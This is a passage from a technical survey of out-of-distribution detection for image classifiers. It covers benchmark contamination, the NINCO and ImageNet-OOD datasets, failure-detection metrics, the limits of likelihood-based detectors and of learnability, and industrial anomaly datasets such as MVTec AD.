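With 400 images per set, sampling error is at most about five percentage points, far too small to explain the high figures.

Some of the contamination is categorical, meaning that the outlier class itself overlaps with an ID class. Places has a class "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet has "hay". The largest group in Species is fungi, which mostly coincides with ImageNet's "mushroom". Other contamination is incidental. A photograph labelled "table knife" may also show a plate, which is an ImageNet class, and the stripes in a "striped" texture may belong to a zebra.

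Comparing lists of class names can't find incidental contamination, and it misses some categorical contamination too. Many test sets take their outliers from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the 1,000 classes were chosen. ImageNet-21K arranges its classes using WordNet, a tree of word meanings that is missing some links. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in the tree, yet most of its pictures show German shepherds, an ID class. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected five sets drawn from ImageNet-21K and found contamination of 20% to 53% in all of them.

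Their definition is arguably too strict. If a classifier's job is to name the main subject of a photograph, an operator may well want it to reject an unknown animal even when there are oranges in the background, so some of the incidental cases could be legitimate outliers. This objection doesn't apply to photographs whose main subject is a hayfield or a mushroom.

SSB-hard matters most for the results in the previous section because it is one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues describe removing 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. They describe no such cleaning for SSB-hard, though they use only 980 of its original 1,000 categories. Even if they dropped the other 20 because of contamination, about 40% of the remaining images would still contain ID objects, assuming the categories are of equal size.

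This contamination limits the score that a good detector can reach. Suppose a detector ranks every true outlier below every ID image but can't tell the contaminated images from ordinary ID images. It correctly orders all the pairs with a true outlier, which are 58.4% of the total, and half of the rest, so its AUROC on SSB-hard is about 79%. Averaged with a perfect score on the other near-OOD set, that gives about 90%. The best near-OOD result in v1.5, 82.2%, is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it looks. A detector could exceed this maximum only by failing to recognise objects from the ID classes.

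### How contamination lowers the scores of better models

Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the problem with a vision transformer and a weaker ResNet-50, both using the MSP with a cut-off of 38%. One photograph from an outlier set shows a desert road with a pole beside it. The transformer recognises the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and confidently accepts the image. The ResNet-50 recognises nothing and rejects it. The benchmark counts the transformer's correct answer as an error and the ResNet-50's failure to recognise the pole as a success. In another photograph, of a flying fox with oranges behind it, the transformer recognises the oranges. The ResNet-50 wrongly predicts "squirrel monkey", but its confidence is below the cut-off, so the benchmark again counts its rejection as a success.

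To measure the effect, they removed the contaminated images from their samples and retested a vision transformer. They report the share of supposed outliers that a detector accepts at the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images. On Species, this error rate fell by 25.6 percentage points for the MSP and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore made both detectors look worse than they were and hidden part of the Mahalanobis detector's advantage. More than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors on Species were images that contained ID objects.

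### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They argue that software cannot clean a difficult test set, because it would have to solve the same problem the set is meant to test, so they checked every image themselves. To help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet class names, they displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions beside each image.

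They left out any image that might belong to an in-distribution (ID) class. The names of ImageNet's orangutan class include both "orangutan" and the Latin name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan fits the first name but not the second, so it can't serve as an outlier. They accepted the northern elephant seal as an outlier, partly because it lacks the external ears of the sea lion, which is an ID class.

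They then tested 11 detection methods on a wide range of networks. The table gives the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images, averaged over the 64 classes. Lower is better. The cosine score applies a softmax to the similarity between an input's features and the mean features of each class.

| Detector | Vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Vision transformer, ImageNet-1K only | ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K only |
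|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.9% | 69.5% | 64.7% | 72.4% |
| Energy | 36.9% | 68.1% | 89.1% | 77.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.7% | 73.6% | 70.5% | 77.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 60.0% | 65.8% | 85.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2% | 57.1% | 60.6% | 69.5% |
| ViM | 32.6% | 69.4% | 65.4% | 78.6% |
| Cosine | 45.0% | 69.8% | 58.6% | 62.1% |

The Mahalanobis distance accepted about half as many outliers as the MSP with the pretrained transformer, but more than the MSP with the ResNet-50. Only the relative Mahalanobis distance and the cosine scores improved on the MSP fairly consistently across all the networks.

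These results bear on whether better classifiers lead to better detection. With the MSP, more accurate networks generally had lower detection error rates. That relation disappeared when Bitterwolf and colleagues instead chose the best detector for each network. Networks trained only on ImageNet-1K then detected outliers about equally well, while most of those pretrained on ImageNet-21K did better. Other kinds of pretraining helped less. Several networks pretrained with CLIP were among the most accurate in the study but were surprisingly poor at detecting outliers.

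Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how much ImageNet-21K pretraining helped between NINCO classes that appear in ImageNet-21K and those that do not. This suggests that the benefit does not come from the network having already seen some of the NINCO classes.

The average does not show that even the best detector fails on some classes. The pretrained transformer with the Mahalanobis distance accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions. It also accepted 84% of the doughnuts, usually as bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, usually as burritos. The fur seals can be told apart from sea lions, since a transformer trained to classify all the ImageNet-21K classes identified 92% of them correctly.

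The dataset comes with 17 "unit tests" of 400 artificial images each, such as the plain black or white pictures that a broken or covered camera could produce. Bitterwolf and colleagues count a test as failed if a detector accepts more than 10% of its images. ViM with the pretrained transformer accepted every white image and 46% of the grey ones. The Mahalanobis distance with the ConvNeXt accepted every black, white and grey image. ViM and both Mahalanobis detectors did best on natural photographs with the pretrained transformer, but each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. The MSP rejected every black, white and grey image with both the transformer and the ConvNeXt.

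### New classes without a new style

NINCO's photographs come from several collections and websites, so they may differ from ImageNet's in style as well as content. A detector that reacts to style could score well without recognising new classes. Yang and colleagues at Princeton built ImageNet-OOD to reduce this covariate shift. They took its images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K.

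They first removed the 1,000 ID classes and every class above or below them in the WordNet tree. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it is above "ice cream", an ID class. They then removed everything below "organism", where the tree is unreliable. It does not link "herbivore" to "cattle", for instance, although their pictures overlap. They also removed classes too close to the broader categories that a classifier might have learned instead of its labels.

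Next, they spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand. They rejected "viola", which people can hardly distinguish from "violin" in a photograph, and "aqualung", because nearly all its pictures show a scuba diver. After a final six-hour review, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained. If one person looked at every image in that review, that person averaged about 0.7 seconds per image and may have missed some familiar objects in the background.

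Excluding organisms makes ImageNet-OOD's labels cleaner but leaves out one of the hardest kinds of outlier. The benchmark can't measure whether a detector recognises an unknown species of seal, for example. NINCO, by contrast, takes 35 of its 64 classes from the Species dataset.

### Sensitivity to style

Yang and colleagues used the new set to compare how strongly detectors react to new classes and to new styles. They divided ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups by each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet-1K image, measured with a separate network trained without labels. They did the same with the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct flagged familiar classes in a new style more readily than new classes. The MSP was less sensitive to distance.

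For example, a ResNet-50 correctly classified a photograph of an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and the MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct each ranked it as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the classifier was still correct, with 98% confidence, and the MSP still ranked the picture above 95% of the outliers. Energy ranked it above only 84%, and ViM and ReAct above about 61%. A single image can't establish how common this is, but the comparison of the 100 groups supports the same conclusion.

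They also ran detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing about any class, so a detector should perform at chance, and the detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD. But they classified blurred ImageNet pictures as OOD and noisy ones as ID, so image statistics alone can shift a score. The experiment doesn't measure how much of a trained network's score comes from these statistics.

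### Small gains over the MSP

In their main test, Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives average AUROCs in per cent. The first two columns of figures use ordinary ImageNet images as ID data. The third uses sketches of ImageNet classes, which a detector should also accept. In the fourth, the detector must flag misclassified ImageNet images as well as outliers.

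| Detector | New classes: OpenImage-O | New classes: ImageNet-OOD | New classes, sketches as ID: ImageNet-OOD | Failures: ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 39.9 | 83.1 |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 38.0 | 84.8 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 | 81.0 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 36.9 | 65.7 |
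| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 | 65.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 | 55.0 |

ASH scored 5.5 points higher than the MSP on OpenImage-O and 0.3 points lower on ImageNet-OOD. No detector improved on the MSP by more than 0.9 points on ImageNet-OOD. When sketches were the ID data, every detector's AUROC was below 50%, which means the detectors usually ranked a sketch of a familiar object as more anomalous than a photograph of an unfamiliar one, though the MSP made this mistake least often.

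These figures are consistent with the large gains on NINCO, which came from a pretrained transformer. All 13 networks here are convolutional, and the relative Mahalanobis distance wasn't among the nine detectors. With a ResNet-50, energy did no better than the MSP on NINCO either (an AUROC of 81.2% against 81.5%). ReAct's low scores may be partly due to its settings, which Yang and colleagues took from its developers' experiments and did not tune for each network.

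Researchers have since adopted the cleaner sets but still use the older ones. The 2025 LogitGap experiments included ImageNet-O, although a fifth of its images inspected in 2023 contained ID objects.

### Why the maximum logit's gain disappears

The maximum logit scored 0.7 points higher than the MSP at finding new classes in ImageNet-OOD but 2.8 points lower at finding failures, even though the same outliers count as OOD in both tests. Yang and colleagues explained this by comparing how the two scores rank different groups of images. The outliers ranked nearly the same under both, and correctly classified ImageNet images ranked slightly higher with the MSP. The main difference was that misclassified ImageNet images ranked higher with the maximum logit.

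Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier labels an ambiguous cat "dog". The MSP gives this cat a lower confidence score than a fox, while the maximum logit gives it a higher one. In a test for new classes, this change counts as an improvement because the cat is ID and the fox is not. But the maximum logit is no better at recognising foxes and is only more confident about a wrong answer. A failure detector should reject both animals.

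### Scoring detectors on the classifier's errors

Jaeger and colleagues argue that most OOD papers don't test their stated goal, which is usually to catch a classifier's mistakes in settings such as hospitals or cars. The papers instead measure whether a detector recognises that an image came from another dataset, whether or not the classifier got it wrong. A detector's score therefore improves when it accepts an ID image, even if the classifier mislabels that image. The tests also leave out most covariate shifts, which can cause mistakes too.

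Researchers on failure detection usually computed an AUROC for separating a classifier's correct answers from its errors. A method that changes training also changes which answers are wrong, so each such method has its own test set. Such a method could raise its AUROC by causing the classifier to make more errors that are easy to detect.

Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), an existing measure from research on classifiers that may decline to answer. It ranks n inputs by confidence and averages the error rate among those accepted, over every possible threshold:

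AURC = (1/n) Σ_k (errors among the k most confident inputs) / k

If a classifier's five answers, in order of decreasing confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates among its one to five most confident answers are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The AURC is the mean of these rates, 0.20. It would be 0.13 if the two wrong answers had the lowest confidence, or 0.16 if the order stayed the same but the last answer were right instead. Better ranking and better accuracy can each lower the AURC.

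The choice of metric can reverse a published result. ConfidNet adds a network trained to predict the probability of the correct class. Monte Carlo dropout runs a classifier repeatedly (50 times in this study) with random parts switched off, and averages the softmax outputs. ConfidNet has the higher failure-detection AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as its developers had claimed. But dropout also makes the classifier more accurate, and its AURC is lower, which is better, on both datasets: 0.0052 against 0.0053 on CIFAR-10, and 0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100.

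### What FD-Shifts found

Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark from six ID datasets, including CIFAR, house numbers, wildlife photographs from camera traps, and medical images. Depending on the dataset, they tested classifiers on ordinary test images, corrupted images, new subclasses of known classes, and new classes. They compared confidence scores from failure detection, OOD detection and related fields, using a small convolutional network and a vision transformer.

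The transformer's CIFAR-100 results show the general pattern. The table converts AURC to a percentage, so each figure is an average error rate among accepted images.

| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 images | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| New subclasses of known classes | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
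| House numbers | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

The OOD detectors had a modest advantage on new classes and did worse on everything else. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. But their baseline is two scores, the ordinary MSP and the version averaged over dropout runs, and neither is always better. Dropout reduced the convolutional network's AURC from 0.062 to 0.053 on camera-trap images but raised the transformer's from 0.063 to 0.304 on shifted medical images.

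This comparison did not include energy, ReAct, ViM or nearest neighbours, but Yang and colleagues later tested all four. The MSP had the highest AUROC in each of their five failure-detection tests, including those with corrupted images, renditions and sketches. They cite papers by Guérin and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Averly and Chao as reaching the same conclusion.

Jaeger and colleagues found that many studies may even have underestimated the MSP. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so a computer rounds a probability such as 0.99999999 to 1. Images with different top probabilities then tie, and the MSP can't rank them. With the transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the test images, and using 64 bits raised the failure-detection AUROC from 86% to 95%. The effect on the convolutional network was marginal because it was less confident. Rounding is unlikely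 to explain the MSP's high error rates on NINCO, where the relevant threshold can lie far below 1, as with the 38% cut-off in the desert road example.

### New classes as a goal of their own

Yang and colleagues accept the finding about failures but defend detecting new classes as a separate task. Some systems need to find new classes so that people can collect examples and retrain the classifier. A biologist with a camera trap may want to see every species that the classifier doesn't know. A failure detector would mix those pictures with blurred photographs of common deer, because it flags likely errors regardless of their cause.

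The two positions disagree less than they seem to. Jaeger and colleagues object to tests for new classes when a paper's stated purpose is to catch a classifier's mistakes, but they accept outlier labels when there is no classification task. Their advice suits someone who wants to withhold unreliable answers. The biologist has a good reason to measure new-class detection, although the ImageNet-OOD results give little reason to prefer a newer detector to the MSP on an ordinary convolutional network.

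For tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues propose leaving misclassified ID images out of the evaluation, so that accepting or rejecting them doesn't affect a detector's score. This would remove the images that account for the maximum logit's apparent gain on ImageNet-OOD.

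## Why a classifier can fail to recognise unfamiliar inputs

None of the nine detectors that Yang and colleagues compared on ImageNet-OOD reached an AUROC of 81% at finding new classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that a better formula would not solve the problem, because a classifier trained only on its own classes may lack the information needed to recognise anything else. Their argument has four premises:

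1. Training teaches a classifier to separate its own classes, so it may never learn what distinguishes them from other things.
2. Feature-based detectors, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data.
3. Logit-based detectors, such as the MSP, measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known class to choose.
4. OOD detection requires a different quantity, the probability that the input came from another distribution.

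One paper concludes that detectors built on a classifier make some errors that no choice of scoring function can fix. For example, a classifier trained on cars and trucks may confidently label a dog "truck" because the dog matches some of the features it uses to recognise trucks, even though anyone can tell a dog from either vehicle.

We can tell what the two kinds of detector measure from their formulas, but the premise about training needs evidence, because a network may learn more than its task requires. For instance, a classifier trained to distinguish cats from airplanes could learn the shape of a cat's face, which would also let it tell cats from dogs.

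### Overlapping and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When the Mahalanobis distance was used to detect dogs as outliers, its AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats. The network only had to separate cats from vehicles, and features shared by many animals are enough for that.

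Three classes are an extreme case, so they also examined two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. To estimate how well any detector could do with these networks' features, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both in-distribution images and outliers, then tested it on held-out examples of each. A real detector never has this information. On the harder outlier sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly.

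The oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC has been called "irreducible error". The name is too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and a curved boundary through the feature space might separate more of the outliers. Contamination may also account for part of the shortfall on Textures.

The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, partly because it uses every feature direction, including those that don't help. In the cat-and-dog classifier, a direction that encodes the background might help detect a house number but only add noise when the outlier is a fox in a garden. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the ID and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by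 more than 10 points on average and, for the transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

A working detector can't select directions this way, because the best ones depend on the outliers, which aren't known in advance. With one transformer, the best 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to discount unhelpful directions using only in-distribution data. With the transformers, they did little better than the plain Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet-OOD, and sometimes worse.

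### Uncertain familiar images and confident outliers

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should have low confidence in any single label for them. Li and colleagues identified these photographs from human annotations and used only them as the in-distribution data. Logit-based detectors then separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

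Outliers can also produce confident predictions. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold can separate the two groups. Across 14 larger networks and three outlier sets for ImageNet, the MSP threshold that keeps 95% of ID images also kept 66.5% of outliers on average. The other logit-based scores averaged more than 60%.

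Two other examples are weaker. The detectors performed near chance on the "striped" images in Textures, but some of those images may show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. A text experiment used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same kind of threshold, BART accepted 95–96% of sentence pairs based on image captions, as many as random guessing would. However, those pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so under the usual convention for images they are covariate-shifted and a detector should accept them. BART also accepted 83–88% of pairs from a different task, adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles.

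### Changes to the score or the training

Combining feature-based and logit-based detectors would help if they failed on different inputs. Li and colleagues added the normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores, which improved detection on Textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. The network computes its logits from its features, so an outlier with the features of a cat also gets the logits of a cat, and both kinds of detector can miss it.

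Outlier exposure with the training outliers from OpenOOD v1.5 improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most sets of new classes, but not of MNIST's handwritten digits, which look very different from those outliers. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on blurred, noisy or otherwise covariate-shifted images of familiar classes.

Adding an explicit "unseen" class worked only when the training outliers resembled the test outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unseen but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. This is a severe test because two kinds of outlier can hardly represent everything else. Outlier exposure also works better when the training outliers are more varied.

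Another proposal is to measure disagreement among the models that fit the training data. Bayesian methods divide the uncertainty of a prediction into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each model + disagreement between models

The disagreement term is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data should reduce it. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited in-distribution data the models would converge and stop disagreeing, even though outliers would still exist. When they estimated the uncertainty in a classifier's final layer and kept its features fixed, detection got worse as the training set grew.

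The paper extends this conclusion to deep ensembles, which train several complete networks, but its experiment did not include one. The final layer has few weights, and enough data can determine them all. Complete networks could make the same predictions for every cat and dog and still make different ones for a fox, because no amount of cat and dog data determines their output for a fox. The objection is therefore weaker against ensembles than against the method tested.

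### When outliers look more likely than familiar images

Another way to detect outliers is to train a generative model, which learns the probability density p(x) of the training images, and flag inputs with low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes densities exactly, on CIFAR-10 and measured densities in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits, and images of house numbers from SVHN averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the log density was on average about 3,300 bits higher for a house-number image than for a CIFAR-10 test image.

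Two other kinds of generative model made the same error. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. Averaging five Glow models did not fix this. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 images, so the problem is not symmetric.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result with an approximation. If the outliers q and the training data p* have the same mean x₀, the difference in average log density is roughly

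½ Tr[H (Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

Here Σ measures how much each dataset varies around the mean, and H is the curvature of the model's log density at that mean. The curvature is negative near a peak, so outliers that vary less than the training data get a higher average log density. Suppose a model has learned a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a constant, its log density is −x²/2, which averages −0.5 over the training data. Outliers with mean 0 and variance 0.25 average −0.125, so the model assigns them a higher likelihood on average.

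The house numbers in SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised an image's density further, as the explanation predicts, and images of a single colour had the highest density. The detailed calculation applies only to a restricted version of Glow, although the ordinary version behaves the same way.

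In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) find that models such as Glow learn correlations between nearby pixels and general transformations that are not specific to the training images. An image of a house number can fit those patterns very well without resembling anything in CIFAR-10.

### Model error or the wrong quantity?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failure to inaccurate density estimates. If the distribution behind CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers, their true density under it is zero, and a high estimate is a mistake. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reproduces the failure with a simple Gaussian model, so the failure doesn't depend on deep networks. It also finds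 that some energy-based models correctly assign lower densities to these outliers, even though their estimates for them can be inaccurate. Assigning outliers lower densities is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the true density.

Li and colleagues think that even an accurate density would be the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is an outlier are

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] × [P(OOD) / P(ID)]

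A generative model trained on in-distribution (ID) data estimates only p(x | ID). In one example, ID values come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the ID data gives an AUROC of 86%. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes it describe the data very badly but raises the AUROC to 92%, because the model now always assigns lower likelihood to larger values.

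This improvement requires knowing that the outliers lie on the right. If their mean were −2, the perfect model would still score 86% and the distorted one 8%. The best density model therefore may not be the best detector for a given outlier set, but there is reason to prefer the accurate model when nothing is known about the outliers.

Their experiments show the same tension. They fitted a Gaussian to the ResNet-50 features of each ImageNet class, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with a generic one. As they did, the fit to ID data got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. The Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed on Textures. It could often reconstruct texture images from noisy copies, even though it had never trained on them.

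### Repairs to the likelihood

Several methods try to remove the part of the likelihood that is unrelated to what an image shows. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) finds that generative models assign higher likelihoods to simpler images, so it corrects the score with an estimate of each image's complexity. The paper reports results comparable to or better than the best detectors of the time.

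*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) describes a related approach that divides an image into meaningful content x_S and background x_B, with p(x) = p(x_S) · p(x_B). Dividing the full likelihood by the background likelihood leaves p(x_S). This works only if the background model captures the background and little else.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. In a Gaussian with 3,072 independent dimensions of variance 1, density is highest at the centre, but nearly every sample lies about √3,072, or 55, units away from it. Their test can flag an input whose likelihood is either above or below the usual range for ID data. It detected the outliers in several of the cases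 where plain likelihood had failed, but it can't detect outliers whose likelihoods match those of the ID data.

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes a variant that measures how steeply the log-likelihood changes around an input. The slope is zero at the centre of the Gaussian and about 55 at a typical sample. The paper cites good results for this score on several benchmarks.

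Li and colleagues reply that typicality depends on which property one measures. The average of the 3,072 coordinates is close to zero for most samples, so the centre is typical by that measure. They also argue that a detector has to ignore some differences between inputs, and that its designer has to choose which ones. For example, if a model trained on 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat learns the frequency of every breed, it may assign a dog a likelihood 100 times lower than a cat's, which doesn't help to detect other animals.

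### What can be learned from familiar data alone

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about the outliers. The intuition is that for any score, there could be outliers concentrated on exactly the inputs that it ranks as most familiar. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study which assumptions are enough. For a detector h, they define the risk as

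R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where α is the share of outliers in use, and R_in and R_out are the average losses on ID inputs and outliers. Detection is learnable for a set of possible distributions if some algorithm, given only ID examples, approaches the lowest achievable risk for all of them as the number of examples grows.

Overlap between the in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data can make it impossible to learn the best rule for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. If some photographs could come from either source, it is best to accept them when outliers are rare and reject them when outliers are common, but training data without outliers can't be used to estimate how common they will be. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC. This metric doesn't depend on the share of outliers, but the training data also can't be used to determine which outliers will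 appear.

Even when the ID and OOD distributions do not overlap, a new photograph might be an unseen example of a known class or an outlier, and any finite set of training images is consistent with both. For detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable across all non-overlapping pairs of distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In the one-class case, the detector must also be able to represent almost any division of the inputs into ID and OOD. Digital images technically meet the finiteness condition, but there are about 10^7,400 possible images of CIFAR size, so the guarantee has little practical value.

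The results are more favourable when a gap separates in-distribution (ID) inputs from outliers. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, analyse a procedure that accepts an input only if the training data rule out its being an outlier. If every outlier lies more than a distance τ from all ID inputs, the procedure accepts everything within τ of a training example. It never accepts an outlier, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as training examples fill the ID region.

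Garov and Chaudhuri also distinguish uniform learnability, where the same number of examples is enough for every distribution in the set, from non-uniform learnability, where the algorithm eventually succeeds but the number it needs depends on the unknown distribution. A gap always guarantees non-uniform learnability, and uniform learnability too if the size of the ID region has a known limit. Without a gap, non-overlapping distributions are still learnable if the density of either the ID data or the outliers changes smoothly enough. With no such assumption, even the non-uniform guarantee fails, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

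These results support the common finding that far-OOD detection is easier. Fang and colleagues say it is an open question whether near-OOD detection is feasible, and they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. Even when a gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, the number of examples needed to fill a region can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions. The gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Photographs of cats and dogs look different, but their features overlapped in the classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks.

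### Replies to the argument

The scores can be useful even if Li and colleagues are right about them. A score can measure label uncertainty and still be higher for most familiar images than for most unfamiliar ones, as the MSP's AUROC of about 80% on ImageNet-OOD shows. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties that the theory's worst cases lack. This argument does not dispute the four premises, only how much the unavoidable errors matter. For an operator who mainly wants to catch wrong answers, the premise about the required quantity doesn't apply, since label uncertainty is close to what failure detection needs. But the operator still can't tell from either point which unfamiliar inputs the detector will miss.

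If only certain kinds of outlier are considered, a detector can be trained on examples of what it must reject. Diers and Pigorsch point out that doctors understand the origin of some medical anomalies well enough to expect future cases to resemble past ones. Detecting them is then ordinary supervised classification, usually with few examples of the anomaly. Li and colleagues accept that an "anything else" class can work when its examples represent what the system will encounter, but consider this unrealistic for tasks such as driving, where each unexpected input may be different. Diers and Pigorsch are more optimistic, reporting that a detector trained on a classifier's softmax outputs, with photographs of food as the only outliers, also detects other kinds of outlier.

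Broad pretraining also challenges this premise. A network pretrained on many kinds of image may already have features that separate dogs from cats, even if its final task is to sort cats from trucks. Li and colleagues agree that this helps. On ImageNet-OOD, the MSP accepted 77% of outliers with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest DINOv2 network. But the features improved slowly with scale, and even with the largest DINOv2 network, the linear oracle's AUROC was more than five points below perfect. The best practical detector did worse than the oracle on every network they compared.

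Pretraining may also help because the network has already seen the outliers. Li and colleagues examined 54 networks and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for some of those trained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the ImageNet-OOD classes. However, the NINCO results suggest that prior exposure does not explain the whole benefit.

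## Anomaly datasets for factory inspection and road scenes

A factory that makes glass bottles has plenty of photographs of good bottles, few of broken ones, and no complete list of the ways a bottle can break. Inspection researchers therefore use a one-class protocol, in which they train a detector only on images of defect-free products, then test whether it can detect defects in new images and locate the defective pixels. The training images have no class labels, so there are no softmax probabilities to score. They also vary far less than photographs of a thousand ImageNet classes, which helps because a defect may change only a small part of the image.

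### MVTec AD

Researchers often tested one-class detectors by relabelling some classes of an ordinary dataset, such as CIFAR-10, as outliers. In *MVTec AD* (2019), Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues at MVTec, a machine-vision software company, objected that such outliers differ too much from the training images to show how a detector would handle subtle flaws. They built a dataset of industrial products instead. According to *MIAD* (2022), another inspection dataset, MVTec AD drove the development of most recent methods.

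MVTec AD covers five textures, such as carpet and leather, and ten objects, such as screws, pills and toothbrushes. It has 3,629 defect-free training images and 1,725 test images. Of the test images, 1,258 show defects, which span 73 types, including scratches, dents and missing parts. Bergmann and colleagues made the defects by hand, aiming for realism, and outlined all 1,888 defective regions.

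The first detectors left a lot of room for improvement. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, rebuilds it and flags whatever it rebuilds badly. On average across the 15 categories, it accepted 82% of the good test images and caught 59% of the defective ones. For screws, the figures were 98% and 39%.

The threshold was part of the difficulty, since designers have to set it without seeing a defect. Bergmann and colleagues chose a minimum defect size for each category, then raised the threshold until the largest region flagged on held-out good images was just below that size. On hazelnuts, a second autoencoder ranked defective pixels above normal ones with an AUROC of 97%, but at the chosen threshold the overlap between its flagged regions and the real defects rounded to zero.

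### PatchCore

PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues published in 2021, needs no training on the product images. It resembles the nearest-neighbour detectors described earlier, but compares small patches instead of whole images:

1. Pass the good images through a network that has already learned from other photographs, such as ImageNet, and leave its weights unchanged.
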